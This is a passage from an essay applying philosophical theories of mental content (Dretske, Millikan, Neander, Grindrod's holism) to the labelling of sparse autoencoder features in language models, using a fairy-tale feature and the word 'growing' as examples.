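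Dretske answered that a state stands for what it has the function of indicating. But the bacterium's magnets could have the function of indicating north, oxygen-free water or both. Dretske therefore added that the creature must be able to learn new ways of detecting the same thing. If it could learn to find oxygen-free water by light or taste, no fixed list of cues would cover everything that produced the state, and the water would be the only constant. This gives a philosophical reason to test features on reworded passages. If a feature became active on new kinds of story opening as training continued, there would be good reason to think it stands for stories. Dretske later seems to have dropped the condition as a general requirement, probably because it implies that innate perceptions can't be wrong.

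For Ruth Millikan, a representation is a message from a producer to a consumer, and it stands for the condition that must hold for the consumer to do its job in the normal way. Snapping feeds the frog only if the target is food, so the frog's state means "food". *PHL471*, a set of lecture notes on Millikan's paper "Biosemantics", similarly holds that the bacterium's magnets direct it away from oxygen, not towards north. For the story feature, the consumer is the model's later layers. Making "princess" more likely helps the model's predictions only if a tale follows, so the feature stands for the start of a tale.

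| What fixes the content | The bacterium's state stands for | Is it wrong near a bar magnet? | Label for the story feature | Is the feature wrong in the banking column? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it responds to (Neander) | The direction of the magnetic field | No | "The phrase 'once upon a time'" | No |
| What it has the function of indicating (Dretske, without the learning condition) | Undecided | Undecided | The phrase and the tale, with the content left open | Undecided |
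| What its user needs (Millikan) | Oxygen-free water | Yes | "The start of a fairy tale" | Yes |

More tests on unusual text would not settle this disagreement. The philosopher Paul Pietroski imagined creatures called kimu, which acquire a mutation that lets them detect red. They like the colour and climb a hill each morning to see it. Evolution favours the mutation only because the climb happens to keep them away from predators called snorf, so on Millikan's theory their internal state means "no snorf here". Pietroski objects that if someone planted a red flag among the snorf, the kimu would run towards it. Millikan can accept that prediction and say the kimu's state is mistaken.

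Neander and Millikan could likewise agree that the story feature is active in the banking column. The label about wording is then the one to use for predicting activations, whichever theory is right, and the label about tales is the one to use for knowing what the model will do with the feature. "The start of a fairy tale" is therefore a situation-reading mistake in a list of what activates features, but it could be correct in an account of what the model uses them for.

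These theories also need adjusting for neural networks, which have no evolutionary history. Landau and Keren favour Nicholas Shea's theory, in which learning and design can also give a state a function. But training rewards a model for predicting text, so in a sense every useful feature is for prediction, just as every useful organ is for survival. A label has to name a more specific function. Landau and Keren suggest studying which parts of a network use a state and what they do with it.

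### Philosophical criteria for features

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) separates a representation's vehicle, the internal state that does the representing, from its content. Researchers use "feature" for both. A sparse autoencoder gives them a candidate vehicle, and the label they attach to it is a hypothesis about its content. *Representation in large language models* (2025) sets out three criteria for testing such a hypothesis, proposed by the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. The internal activity must carry information about the property it is said to represent, the system must use that information in its task, and the activity must be able to misrepresent the property.

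Exemplars give some evidence for the first criterion and steering for the second, but labellers rarely address the third by asking what would count as an error. *Representation in large language models* rejects the third criterion because the same representation can lead to success in one algorithm and failure in another, so misrepresentation doesn't explain failure by itself. The criterion is still useful for labels because it rules out those that are stretched to fit every activation.

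*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes an artificial network that can make such an error. Judging by its causal role, part of the network has the job of representing whether two shapes are the same. It represents one pair of different shapes as the same, which may help explain the network's wrong answer. We can identify the error because this part's role in the task is clear, whereas the role of a feature in a large language model usually isn't.

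*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a feature for a concept as a structure in the model's activity that both predicts the concept's presence or expression and is causally relevant to it. The story feature predicts fairy tales well and makes the model more likely to write about princesses, so it could count as a feature for fairy tales, though it predicts the phrase even better. The definition rules out features that have no effect on the model, but when two concepts usually occur together, it doesn't determine which one a feature is for.

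### Atoms, networks and "growing"

The objection could be restated more broadly, as a claim about how meaning works in general. Atomism is the view that each meaningful unit has its meaning independently of all the others. Holism is the view that expressions mean what they do at least partly because of their relations to one another. In *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, Grindrod (2026) asks which view fits language models better. Grindrod and colleagues had earlier argued for holism, on the grounds that models represent words by how close they are in meaning to other words. Sparse autoencoders seem to suggest instead that the meaning of "king" might be a sum of features such as "masculine", "royal" and "leader".

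The autoencoder rebuilds the model's activity by adding features together, but a feature could be useful for this without being a component of a word's meaning. Grindrod makes the point with an analogy. Suppose we print every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten columns. We could rebuild many words from the same columns, but the columns would be parts of printed shapes, not parts of meanings.

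Grindrod then examines the word "growing" in the *Moby-Dick* sentence where Ishmael finds himself "growing grim about the mouth". Only four features from the small model that Bricken and colleagues studied were noticeably active.

| Researchers' label | Activation, as a percentage of the maximum |
|---|---|
| "grow" / "grown" | 45.44 |
| Words predicting "me", "myself" or "I" (marked as uncertain) | 15.02 |
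| Word endings with "-ing" | 12.43 |
| Physical or body-related verbs | 8.29 |

Grindrod thinks the first feature captures most of the word's core meaning and leaves little for the others to add. The labels support this, though the percentages are not shares of the meaning. One label describes the word's form, and another describes the pronouns the model may predict. Based on the last feature's exemplars, Grindrod thinks it responds to verbs used with body parts, as in "his knees flexed". The mention of Ishmael's mouth comes later in the sentence, so it can't have activated the feature, which may instead reflect the words the model predicted would follow. If so, at least two of the four features are partly about the word's company.

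Grindrod chose "growing" because it is unusually simple, which should have favoured the idea that features are parts of meanings. Larger dictionaries seem to fit that idea even less well. The largest have far more features than a language has words, and the pressure to use few features at a time can produce odd ones, such as "women's names other than Lily", or "blue square" instead of "blue" and "square". Grindrod says the method looks more like a form of atomism, because it produces a flat list of separately labelled features and shows little about how they relate.

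Grindrod nevertheless concludes that features fit a holistic picture. On this view, features are meaningful units alongside words rather than parts that make up word meanings, and features with similar meanings lie close together. Grindrod adds that the features must be countable. If every direction between two features were another feature, there would be infinitely many, and they couldn't form a network of separate points. Grindrod thinks this is unlikely, since we wouldn't expect a meaningful feature halfway between "salt" and "air conditioning". But some meanings do lie between features. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom found that "many of" activated both a feature for "some of" and one for "all of" in Gemma 2. This complicates Grindrod's picture but doesn't refute it, because Grindrod allows for some continuous meanings, such as the threshold for calling someone tall.

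### When the context changes

Holism doesn't make every association part of a feature's content. Even on a strong version in which each association contributes something, some labels would hold up better than others in new contexts. A feature might respond only to the phrase "once upon a time." If that phrase opened a fairy tale in 98 percent of its uses in children's books and 5 percent of its uses in newspapers, the label "the start of a fairy tale" would fit only those percentages of the passages that activate the feature. The label "the phrase 'once upon a time'" would fit all of them in both.

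A holist can therefore treat content as the part of a feature's company that stays the same when the rest changes. The distinction between content and company is then a matter of degree and depends on which changes we try. A label might still fit when the topic changes, but not when the text is ironic or in another language. This view also explains how company can become content. If newspapers started using "once upon a time" only for stories, the two labels would become harder to tell apart, and the difference would matter less for most purposes.

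The label "guilt" may fit a feature in people's confessions but not in a model's account of its own work, and that change of context is the one that matters to developers.
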